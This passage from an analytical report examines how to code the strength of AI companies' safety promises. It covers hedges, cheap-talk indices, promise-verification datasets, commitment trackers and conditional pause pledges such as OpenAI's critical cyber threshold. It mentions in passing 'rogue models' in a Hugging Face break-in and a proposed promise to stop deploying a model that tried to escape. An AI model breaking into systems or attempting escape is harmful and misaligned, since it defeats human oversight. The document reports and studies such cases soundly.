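The linguist Ken Hyland found that academic writers often hedge for honest reasons, not just to avoid commitment. *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (Hyland 2005) describes three uses of hedges, which are extremely common in academic writing. They can report uncertainty accurately, as when a scientist writes "X may cause Y" because nobody knows yet. They also protect the writer's reputation if the claim turns out to be wrong, and they show respect for readers by leaving them room to disagree. Hyland warns that it is often impossible to assign a single motive to a particular hedge.

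In 56 research articles from eight disciplines, Hyland counted an average of 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words. Marketing articles had 20 and philosophy articles 18.5, compared with 9.6 in physics. Hyland's explanation is that physicists can take more shared knowledge for granted, while writers in marketing or philosophy have to argue harder for their claims. The lower rate in physics is therefore not good evidence that physicists are twice as committed to their claims as marketing scholars. A comparison of articles and university textbooks in the same three disciplines found almost three times as many hedges in the articles, because textbooks mostly present claims that the field has already accepted.

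The opposite of a hedge is a booster, a word such as "clearly" or "definitely" that expresses certainty. Writers can use both in one passage. A biology textbook that Hyland quotes introduces a discarded theory about fungi with "It was argued that" and then switches to "We now know". In the invented sentence, "always" is a booster and "strive" is a hedge. "Always" makes the sentence sound firmer, but it modifies "strive", so the company would still keep its word if it tried every time and released an untested model anyway.

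Coders of AI company statements need to check whether a hedge applies to a promise or to a factual claim. "Our tests may miss dangerous capabilities" is a hedged factual claim, and it is probably true. Lowering a company's score for that "may" would favor a rival that wrote "Our tests catch every dangerous capability". A hedge should lower the commitment-strength code only when it weakens what the speaker says it will do.

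### Why filings and blog posts differ

A company's wording also depends on where it appears. Hyland (1998), in *Exploring corporate rhetoric*, compared metadiscourse in chief executives' letters and directors' reports from the same annual reports. Metadiscourse is the wording writers use to guide readers and signal their own attitude, including hedges and boosters. Hyland concluded that executives write the letters mainly to persuade. An AI company's blog post has a similar purpose, so its confident wording may reflect the type of document more than the company's plans.

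American securities law gives lawyers good reason to fill company filings with "may", "could" and "no assurance". Shareholders can sue a company if its statements about the future misled them. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies a "safe harbour" from these lawsuits for many forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. A company can qualify by identifying a statement as forward-looking and adding "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make things turn out differently. The safe harbour does not cover statements made in an initial public offering, but courts apply a similar doctrine under which specific warnings can defeat a claim that a forecast was misleading.

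Suppose the company behind the invented sentence is publicly traded. Its annual report might say, "We may be unable to arrange outside testing before a release, which could harm our reputation." This sentence is compatible with the one in the blog post, since it warns that the company might miss the goal the blog post describes. But it contains two weak modal words and no strong ones, while the blog post has two strong ones and no weak ones. A reader who compared only these counts might wrongly conclude that the company had backed away from its pledge, or that it was telling investors one thing and the public another.

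Analysts can reduce the problem by removing standard legal text before counting words. Loughran and McDonald left out the exhibits attached to 10-Ks partly for this reason. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, most filings included a certificate signed by the chief executive, whose standard wording contains "untrue", "omit" and "fraud". Counting these words would have made the filings of honest companies appear more negative.

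Another adjustment is to compare each document with others of its kind. In the *Internet Appendix* to their article, Loughran and McDonald took each filing's share of negative words, subtracted the previous year's average for the industry, and divided the result by the previous year's standard deviation. Their main findings on negative words still held. An analyst of AI companies could do the same for modal words, comparing filings only with filings and posts only with posts. But there are so few leading AI companies that the average would depend on a handful of documents, so it may be better to compare each company's filing with its own from the year before.

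### The cheap talk index

Trained classifiers take more account of context than word lists do. A classifier is a program that learns to sort text from examples that people have labelled. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, used classifiers to measure what share of companies' climate promises is vague. They started with ClimateBERT, a language model trained on about two million paragraphs of climate-related news, research abstracts and company reports. They applied it to 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020 from firms in the MSCI World index, which covers about 1,500 large listed companies.

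The software looks for passages that contain climate commitments and then sorts these into specific and unspecific ones. In an article for PRI, an investor network whose initials stand for Principles for Responsible Investment, the researchers describe specific commitments as "numerical and quantifiable". The index is a simple ratio:

cheap talk index = unspecific commitment passages ÷ all commitment passages

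The index is the share of commitment passages that are unspecific, so a report with 40 commitment passages, 28 of them unspecific, scores 0.7. A report with no commitments has no score because the denominator is zero, which usefully stops an analyst from ranking a company that makes no commitments below one that makes vague ones. But a company could improve its score by deleting vague promises, without promising anything more. A company with 40 specific commitments and 60 vague ones also scores worse (0.6) than a company with one of each (0.5).

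The invented sentence would probably count as a commitment, but it is harder to predict whether it would count as specific. It contains the number "three", which refers to last year's tests and not to how many models the company will test in future. A human coder can see this, but a classifier that has learned to associate numbers with specific promises might miss it, especially if it learned from climate reports, where numbers often appear in emissions targets.

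Mistakes like this affect the index even if they are random. Suppose a classifier mislabels one in five vague commitments and one in five of the rest. A company whose commitments are 70 per cent vague would score 0.62, and one whose commitments are 30 per cent vague would score 0.38. The real gap of 40 points would appear as 24. Bingler and colleagues chose a language model over keywords partly because earlier research had found such models far more accurate. They also cite evidence that companies adjust their wording when they expect software to read it, which could distort any measure that companies know about.

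According to the researchers' presentation of the study, companies that supported the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, a set of voluntary reporting recommendations, had at least as much cheap talk as others. Setting a target verified by the Science Based Targets initiative made no clear difference. Companies targeted by Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses large emitters to change, scored about 0.04 to 0.06 lower on the index. Pressure from investors who read the promises may have led companies to write more specific ones, but the data show only an association.

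The results on emissions matter most for predicting conduct from wording, and they are mixed. Over the full period from 2010 to 2020, cheap talk had no clear link with changes in emissions. From 2017 to 2020, companies with higher cheap talk scores increased their total emissions more. For emissions from companies' own operations and the energy they bought, the link appeared in only one of the two versions of the analysis for those years. Cheap talk may have become a warning sign as climate pledges spread, but this result depends on the choice of years and needs confirming.

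Companies that had received more bad press over environmental incidents had more cheap talk, and companies with more cheap talk went on to receive more bad press, especially after 2017. Bingler and colleagues suggest that some companies use vague promises to repair their image. Trouble at a company may also lead to both bad press and vague promises, without either causing the other.

The index does not measure a company's stance on climate policy. A company could set specific targets for its own emissions while lobbying against climate laws and still get an excellent score. Morio and Manning's *An NLP Benchmark Dataset for Assessing Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* addresses stance with about 10,000 documents from LobbyMap, a platform that records companies' positions on climate policy.

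### Matching promises with evidence

Seki, Shu and colleagues (2025) went further in *ML-Promise* by asking whether a company backs up each promise. Their dataset contains 3,010 passages from ESG reports in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Annotators gave each passage up to four labels. The last column shows their agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

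| Label | What the annotator decides | Possible answers | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Whether the passage contains a promise | Yes, no | 0.65–0.96 |
| Evidence | Whether it shows the company acting on the promise | Yes, no | 0.71–0.88 |
| Clarity | How well the evidence supports the promise | Clear, not clear, misleading | 0.62–0.80 |
| Timing | When a reader could check the result | Within 2 years, 2–5 years, longer than 5 years, other | 0.60–0.89 |

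Seki and colleagues define a promise as any statement of a company's principles, commitments or strategy on ESG matters. "We believe in responsible AI" could qualify under that definition. The invented sentence gets a "yes" with or without "strive to", so the label does not distinguish an intention from a commitment.

The other labels are more useful here. The sentence gets a "yes" for evidence, because the company says experts tested three models. Clarity would probably be "not clear", since a reader can't tell whether the company released three or twelve powerful models last year. Timing would be "other", because the sentence has no date. Neither the word count nor the cheap talk index compares the promise with the company's record in this way.

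When a promise comes with several pieces of evidence, the annotators label it according to the least clear piece, so a company can't hide a weak example among strong ones. If several actions support one promise, they base the timing on the slowest. They measure time from the date of the report, not the date when somebody reads it. A codebook for AI statements could adopt all of these rules.

Some of the labels still look generous. One retailer writes that it "will continue to promote community-based SDGs initiatives" (projects linked to the United Nations' development goals). Its evidence is that 27 stores use a certain type of basket and more than 2,000 have food-collection boxes made from ocean plastic. The annotators labelled the pair of promise and evidence "clear" and the timing "within 2 years". The evidence is concrete, but the promise is so vague that it's hard to imagine how the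 retailer could break it. Coders therefore need to judge the precision of the promise separately from the quality of the evidence.

The "misleading" label has a different problem, which is that it can depend on intent. Readers can usually tell whether evidence is relevant, but they can only guess whether a company meant to deceive. In another example, a carmaker promises electric vehicles and driver-assistance technology, then writes about product quality and customer service. The label fits in the sense that the second part does not support the first. But *SemEval-2025 Task 6* (Chen, Seki and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a competition built around the same labels, applies it when evidence "appears intentionally deceptive".

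Seki and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, giving it six similar passages as examples each time. They measured its performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses cases or raises false alarms. On the English passages it scored 0.87 for promises, 0.76 for evidence, 0.69 for timing and 0.47 for clarity. Its best clarity score was 0.94, in Korean, but about 95 per cent of the Korean pairs in the test set were "clear", so a system that always gave that answer would have been right nearly every time.

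The competition, PromiseEval, was part of SemEval, a regular series of language-processing contests. Ten teams shared their results. The table gives the best overall team score in each language, and the score of the organisers' own system.

| Language | Best team | Organisers' system |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.678 | 0.677 |
| French | 0.677 | 0.661 |
| Chinese | 0.561 | 0.360 |
| Korean | 0.549 | 0.636 |
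| Japanese | 0.531 | 0.606 |

The top English team scored 0.76 for promises and 0.78 for evidence, but 0.65 for clarity and 0.53 for timing. Chen and colleagues think clarity and timing were harder because they involve more subjective judgement, and annotators had also agreed less about them. These systems are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models may well do better, but they can't settle the right answer where the annotators disagreed.

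Percentages of promises can also mislead when the passages were selected differently. In the competition data, annotators found promises in about three-quarters of the English passages but fewer than half of the Chinese ones, which came from Taiwanese companies' reports. According to Chen and colleagues, the Chinese annotators had labelled every page, while those working in other languages had concentrated on sections where promises were likely. The gap therefore doesn't show that Taiwanese companies promise less. An analyst who compared one AI company's whole website with another's safety policy would create the same kind of false difference.

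The labels in "promise verification" currently show whether a company has offered evidence to support its promise, but they don't verify that the company kept it. The evidence comes from the same company-written document as the promise. Seki and colleagues plan to follow promises from year to year, aiming to assess by 2030 which goals companies met.

### Registers of targets

Net Zero Tracker follows promises over time and relies less on wording. It is a public database, run by a group of research and policy organisations, of the net-zero emissions targets set by countries, regions, cities and about 2,000 of the world's largest listed companies. It records whether each company has no target, a proposal under discussion, a public pledge, a target written into its corporate strategy, or a target it has achieved. It distinguishes achievements that a company has declared itself from those that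 an outside body has validated. It also separately records details such as the target year, interim targets, the emissions covered and whether the company has published a plan.

Under this approach, the invented sentence is a pledge with no end date and no plan. If the company copied it into its formal safety policy, the pledge's status would rise even with the same wording. That seems right, because a rule that staff are supposed to follow is harder to drop than a line in a blog post. Rajamani used the location of a treaty provision in a similar way. A register also lets analysts record that a company has weakened or abandoned a target, which they could easily miss by reading only its latest report.

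The status scale mixes commitment with compliance. A written strategy is a stronger commitment than a pledge, whereas "achieved" describes what the company did.

A register of AI commitments would also need a status for promises whose conditions have not yet been met. Net-zero targets rarely need one because they normally have a year attached, so everybody knows when to check them. OpenAI's pledge to pause at the "critical" level had a trigger but no date. The register would need another status for cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where outsiders could not tell whether the promise applied.

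## How existing trackers score AI companies

Several groups record what AI companies have promised, and some score the companies. The groups read many of the same documents but measure different things, so a company can do well on one tracker and badly on another.

*Lab Statements on AI Governance*, by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, is an early table of the governance proposals that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic supported, mostly in statements from 2023. AI Lab Watch, a website run by Zach Stein-Perlman, has a page listing companies' commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the companies that have published a safety policy. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked whether companies kept the promises they made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White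 House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, does the same for companies' earlier promises to the White House. The broadest tracker is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on their overall safety practices.

| Tracker | Unit scored | Scale | Sources | Whose words or acts | When nothing turns up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
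| Wang and colleagues | One company on one part of a White House commitment | 0 or 1 | Documents the company published | The company | 0, but 1 for watermarking if the company has no relevant models |
| Future of Life Institute | One company in one of six domains | Letter grades, A+ to F | Company documents, news, test results, a survey | The company, its executives, staff and trade groups | The evidence sheet notes the gap and reviewers decide what it means |
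| The Midas Project | One company on the Seoul promise | Whether it met each component | Safety policies due by the deadline | The company | A missing policy is a broken promise |
| METR | One company | Published a policy or not | Published policies | The company | The company is not on the list |
| AI Lab Watch | One commitment | None | Public commitments, with readers' tips | The company | Some gaps appear as commitments nobody has made |
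| Wei and colleagues | One company on one proposal | Supports, could support, blank | Blog posts, testimony, consultation responses | The company and its executives | Blank |

### Thirty questions about the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous capabilities, guarding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), watermarking, and public reporting.

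Wang and colleagues could not score these commitments directly, because the text seldom specifies how much a company has to do. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that reuse the original wording. One sentence on societal risks became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. They wrote a test for each indicator. Only Google and Inflection passed the one on trust and safety, which required a company to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

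Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, producing 480 scores. They used only material that the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They considered it fairer to exclude leaks, news reports and outside analysis because each company then controlled the evidence about itself. They collected key documents by hand and used an AI search tool to look for more. Two team members scored every item separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

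OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3 per cent. Anthropic scored 80.0 per cent, Google 76.7 and Microsoft 73.3, while Apple came last with 13.3. The mean score was 53.3 per cent. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6.

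Because the companies signed nearly the same text, firmer or softer phrasing cannot explain why OpenAI scored so much higher than Apple. For the same reason, the scores do not measure how strongly the commitments are worded. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) contains promises of different strengths, and it states only that companies "intend" them to remain in effect until regulation covers the same issues.

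The July version of the text applied only to models more powerful than any then available, but the September version changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024 regardless of version, so a company could get a 0 for a model that its promise did not cover.

### Missing evidence and missing products

A score of 0 can also mean that the search found no evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish information, so a company could fulfill most of the others privately and still score badly. Security is the hardest to score from public information, because a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights might help somebody steal them.

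Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on model-weight security. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 per cent in their abstract but 22.9 per cent in their results. The lower figure fits their other numbers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and the remaining two companies, Amazon and Google, must have met one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 16.7 per cent.

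Half of the companies passed all four watermarking indicators because they made no models that generate audio or images and so had nothing to watermark. This added 13.3 percentage points to their scores, as much as Apple scored in total. Apple did have such models, and it scored zero on all four indicators.

Palantir, which mainly sells data-analysis software, scored 11 out of 30, or 36.7 per cent. If the watermarking items were treated as not applicable, it would have scored 7 out of 26, or 26.9 per cent. Companies lost points when they had published no evidence and gained points when they had no product to watermark, and neither effect is visible in the total. Separate entries for "nothing found" and "not applicable" would have shown both.

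Some of the passes were also generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The rule is consistent and probably the only workable one for a commitment as vague as "protecting children". But a score of 1 shows only that the company did something relevant, not that it kept its promise.

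Trackers can fill gaps in the public record by asking companies directly. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, wrote to companies about progress on their AI pledges. Amazon replied that it continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments", and mentioned testing, industry partnerships and work on tracing the origin of content. The reply is evidence of what Amazon wants credit for, but a scorer would still have to check the claim of compliance against another source.

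### Expert grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

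The index's reviewers graded against an absolute standard and chose how much weight to give each indicator. This lets an expert disregard a trivial indicator, but it also makes the grades hard to reconstruct. Anyone who disagrees with Wang and colleagues about watermarking can change four scores and recalculate the total. Nobody outside the institute can do this with the index, because individual reviewers' grades are confidential and their weights were not written down.

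The table gives the overall results, with the grades for two of the domains.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Answered the survey | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No | D- | C- |
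| xAI | F | 0.65 | No | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No | F | F |

One sentence in the index lists OpenAI's grade as a C+, but the tables list it as a C. The C is probably right, because a C+ starts at 2.3 and the institute appears to round down. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and xAI missed a passing grade by 0.05. The numerical scores show the gaps between companies more accurately than the letter grades do.

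The five companies that answered the institute's survey also have the five highest scores. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it. Answering could also have raised a company's score directly, because taking part is itself an indicator and the answers are used as evidence for other indicators.

Answering a question can also expose a company to more specific criticism than leaving it blank. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to its internal use of new models. It said that outsiders had finished testing only "after some period of broad internal use", and the institute now recommends that it test earlier.

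### How the index records silence

The evidence sheets given to reviewers separate missing statements from refusals more carefully than the final grades do. For the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Meta "declined to sign", while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had "no public stance". It also recorded "no public stance" for xAI on several bills, including SB 315, an AI safety bill in Illinois. The labels are not entirely consistent. For New York's RAISE Act, another AI safety bill, xAI has "no public stance" but Anthropic and OpenAI have "N/A", which seems to mean the same thing.

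The grading did not always preserve these distinctions. The sheet lists OpenAI as having "no public stance" on SB 53, a California law on transparency about advanced AI, but the index's summary of the reviewers' comments criticises OpenAI for "opposing SB 53". The reviewers may have been thinking of OpenAI's letter urging California's governor to harmonise the state's rules with federal and global ones, which the sheet lists under a different heading. A coder could reasonably read the letter as opposition to the bill or as a general preference for national rules. Because the index records no stance in one place and opposition in another, readers cannot tell which interpretation affected the grade.

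Reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the little evidence they found on how companies treat whistleblowers. Some saw "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation there. All three companies got an F for governance. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice using public evidence, but a single letter grade doesn't show that uncertainty.

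### Whose position counts as the company's

In October 2025 a broad coalition published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The indicator for this statement covers whether a "company" has endorsed it, but the evidence sheet separates the signatories by role. Six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind had signed, but nobody from the leadership of those companies had. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, had signed. The entry for the other five companies is "none".

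This is a good way to record speaker authority, and it leaves readers to decide how far a chief executive's signature speaks for Z.ai.

Lobbying is harder to attribute. The sheet lists the Computer & Communications Industry Association's opposition to the Illinois bill under both Google and Meta, because both companies are members. Under OpenAI, it lists a political fund co-founded by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, along with the company's statement that it does not directly fund such groups. If these facts were left out, companies could oppose regulation through other groups without any effect on their records. But a trade association can take a position that some members dislike, so "member of a group that opposed the bill" should remain a separate entry from "opposed the bill". The sheet makes this distinction, but each reviewer then has to decide how much of the association's position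 to attribute to Google or Meta.

The institute also has a stake in some of what it measures. Of the ten indicators for information sharing, one rewards companies for supporting the superintelligence statement, which the institute describes as its own, and another rewards them for answering its survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. The absolute grades should therefore be read with caution, since a panel less worried about extinction might not have failed six companies on existential safety. The ranking may depend less on such views, although a different panel could also have weighted the indicators differently.

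Mistral objected on other grounds, telling Axios that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models, because their customers decide how to fine-tune and deploy the models and can add their own safety controls. The objection is partly valid, since one indicator scores companies on whether they prevent users from removing safeguards through fine-tuning, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. But it does not explain why Mistral had not published the safety framework it had promised at Seoul. A company can write down how it assesses risks whether or not it releases its weights.

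### When a missing document breaks a promise

The Seoul promise was unusually easy for trackers to check. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish, by 10 February 2025, frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. A company with no public framework after that date had broken the promise. A lack of publication would be much weaker evidence that a company had broken the White House commitments on security, which it could keep without publishing anything.

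The Midas Project reported shortly after the deadline that most signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had "failed to live up to every component of the promise". This could mean that they missed every component or that they missed at least one. The second reading is more plausible, because METR includes Meta among twelve companies that have published a safety policy. Publishing a policy was only part of the promise. The signatories also promised to give the work "sufficient resources", according to the Seoul text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, and no one can verify that by reading a policy.

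METR's list is narrower and shows only which companies have published a policy, out of a group that grew to twenty when four more joined the Seoul commitments. A listed company may have a weak policy or fail to follow it. The significance of a company's absence depends on what it had promised.

The Future of Life Institute's sheets supply that missing information for four companies with no published framework. Z.ai and Mistral broke a promise, because they had signed the Seoul commitments, which DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never did. The index's grades for safety frameworks do not reflect this difference. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a D-, and Mistral and DeepSeek both got an F. That is defensible for a measure of how well companies manage risk, because the public is no safer when a company has avoided making promises. A measure of whether companies keep their word would need to separate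 the companies that signed from those that did not.

### Lists of commitments and positions

AI Lab Watch starts from the promises themselves. In a post announcing his commitments page, Stein-Perlman argues that companies should sometimes explain what they plan to do in different situations, but should distinguish those plans from binding commitments. This distinction is close to the one between "intends" and "commits" on the scale of force. If a tracker listed both as "commitments", a company that changed an honestly stated plan because circumstances changed would appear to have broken a promise.

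Stein-Perlman keeps the list of promises separate from the site's scorecard, so adding one does not automatically raise a company's score. His post also names several worthwhile commitments that no company had made at the time, such as a promise to stop deploying a model once it had demonstrably tried to escape, or anything concrete about using external auditors. Naming the missing promises is much more informative than leaving a blank, because readers can see what he looked for.

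Such a list needs regular updating, or it can underrate companies that have since promised more and overrate those that have since promised less. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was crediting Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, which at least partly fill one of the gaps. The institute says AI Lab Watch was last updated in September 2025, before the institute's reviewers found that leading companies had weakened their promises to pause.

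Wei and colleagues recorded positions instead of commitments. Their table has a row for each proposal, such as independent audits before release or a limit on computing power for new models, and a column for each of the three companies. Each cell shows whether the company supports the proposal, could support it or supports something similar. They left a cell blank if they found nothing. They spent nine person-hours on the whole exercise and warn that a longer search might have found something for the blank cells.

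The table also counts how many companies support each proposal. These counts are less careful than the labels because they include "could support", a useful label for doubtful cases, as support. Independent review before training has a support count of three, but only OpenAI has a plain "yes". The entry for Google DeepMind refers to internal reviews, and the one for Anthropic refers to registering large training runs in advance.

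A "yes" in the table also covers statements that commit a company to very different degrees, such as a promise to the White House and a proposal that a chief executive put to the Senate. A separate column shows whether the companies already do what the proposal describes, which at least separates practice from opinion. The table works well as a record of stance, but a coder would have to return to the linked sources to find out whether a company had bound itself to anything.

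### Wording, conduct and mixtures of the two

Wei and colleagues and AI Lab Watch's commitments page measure wording in a broad sense, by recording what companies have said. Other studies measure it by grading the text of safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of these policies and found that vague wording often makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would score only 54 per cent, three times the median. SaferAI, a nonprofit that also rates safety policies, updated its ratings in July 2026. These scores rate policies as written, so a company could score highly without following its own policy.

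Wang and colleagues measure conduct, though only conduct that companies chose to disclose. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, does something similar in a tracker covering 2025 and 2026, which compares leading organisations with the rest of the field on four information-sharing practices. For example, it found significant progress among the leaders in sharing data about how people use AI, and limited progress elsewhere. The tracker does not record whether organisations had promised to do these things, so it cannot show whether they kept their promises.

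The Seoul promises make it harder to separate what companies say from what they do, because companies mostly promised to write a document. METR's list shows whether that document exists. The Midas Project also checked the document against the promise, which required judging its wording. Neither exercise shows what a company would do if one of its models reached a danger threshold.

The AI Safety Index deliberately mixes wording and conduct. The safety frameworks domain grades policies, the current harms domain grades test results and incidents, and the information sharing domain combines signatures, disclosures and lobbying. Meta got a C- for its framework and a D- for current harms, while Alibaba Cloud got the reverse. Averaging the domains puts Meta ahead overall and hides this difference. The domain grades are more useful than the overall grade for comparing what companies write with what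 they do.

None of these trackers scores how far a statement binds its speaker. OpenAI's 83.3 per cent and Anthropic's C+, for example, do not show which company has gone furthest towards committing itself to a slowdown. The index's evidence sheets and AI Lab Watch's list are better starting points for that question, because they preserve individual statements that a coder can trace and read in full.

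## Statements that depend on a condition

Many AI company statements about slowing down are conditional, and readers easily miss the condition. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* stated that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The next day, Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause". A coder who worked from the news story would miss both the condition and the fact that Anthropic was mainly asking for the option to pause.

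### Why a condition is not a step in force

It would be a mistake for a codebook to put all conditional promises on a separate step between endorsing a pause and committing to one, as two more invented companies show.

- Company F: "We will stop training this model if outside testers find that it can break into a well-defended network unaided."
- Company G: "We will slow down as much as safety requires."

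Company G's statement has no condition, so the extra step would rank it above F's. But suppose most experts expect F's model to pass that test within months. When it does, F will have to stop, and the testers will know if F doesn't. G can train at full speed for years and claim that safety required nothing more.

Conditional statements can have any degree of force. "We would support a pause if our rivals joined" is an endorsement, while "We will pause if our rivals join" is a commitment, although both have the same condition. Coders should therefore rate the force of the words as if the condition already held, and record the condition in a separate entry.

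The likelihood of the condition also needs its own dated entry, because it is a forecast that can change. In January 2026, Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* described international coordination on AI as looking more and more like "a pipe dream". By July, more than a thousand AI company employees were petitioning for it. A promise conditional on that coordination would have deserved a different likelihood entry in July than in January, although its wording and force had not changed.

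### What the condition depends on

Most conditions in AI companies' statements depend on one of four things. The table gives typical answers to three questions about each, though the answers for a particular statement can differ.

| The condition depends on | Can an outsider tell when it holds? | Can the speaker influence it? | How likely is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own test results | Seldom, unless the company or an outside tester publishes them | Yes, because the company usually picks the tests and the threshold | Fairly likely as models improve |
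| Rivals' conduct | Releases are public, but training is easy to hide | Partly, by making a matching offer or helping to build ways of checking | Weaker safeguards at one rival are likely, a pause by all of them is not |
| Government action | Usually, because laws and agencies are public | Partly, by lobbying for it or against it | Varies with the country and the year |
| Agreement by every country | Signatures are public, but compliance is hard to see | Hardly | Very unlikely |

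The more likely a condition is to be met, the easier it tends to be for the company to interpret in its own favour. A company's own test results are the most likely trigger for a pause, but they are also the easiest to interpret this way. An agreement by every country would be impossible to fake, but nobody expects one soon.

### The company's own tests

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, contains a conditional promise that AI companies made in May 2024. The companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot apply mitigations that keep its risks below certain thresholds. The word "commit" puts this promise at the top of the scale of force. Earlier in the same clause, the companies agree only to describe the processes they "intend to follow" when a model reaches a threshold.

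The promise is less demanding than its verb suggests, because each company sets its own thresholds. It should do so with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". The company also assesses whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue. A note at the end of the text says that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but doesn't specify who should be able to assess this. Companies must be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.

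The companies may also change their approach as the science develops, if they publish an update with their reasons. A company that found its threshold inconvenient could raise it and explain why. For a coder, the Seoul promise is a commitment whose condition the company largely controls and outsiders can rarely check.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets more specific conditions. For cybersecurity, a model is "critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It is also critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI should then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards suited to that level.

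Several details weaken the instruction to halt. It appears in a column of "guidelines", and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decisions, though the board can reverse them. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate standards, which could happen before it puts them into practice, although another passage requires working safeguards during development. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became critical.

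Outsiders could not settle whether the Hugging Face break-in had reached the threshold, partly because of how the threshold is worded. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models*, quotes Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, who thought "a plain reading" would make the models critical. But Johnson also thought this could be disputed, because it was unclear whether the flaws the models had exploited covered "all severity levels".

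A different model later met the condition, and OpenAI disclosed this itself. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the critical threshold, the first model the company had placed at that level.

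So the condition was realistic, and a coder who had dismissed it as remote in 2025 would have been wrong within about sixteen months. Much depended on OpenAI's own judgement, and no outsider could have established from public evidence that Astra had met the condition. OpenAI acted before it was certain, which was more cautious than waiting for proof. By 18 August, however, it was already planning to change the framework that contained the condition.

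Sam Altman described OpenAI's position more loosely, writing that the company had "always said we would take action if we felt" that its models' capabilities were outrunning safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is a hedge, because the condition depends on what the company feels and the "action" is unspecified. The same article reports Anthropic's view that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Anthropic was also judging its own condition, and it concluded that no pause was due.

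### Clauses that release a company

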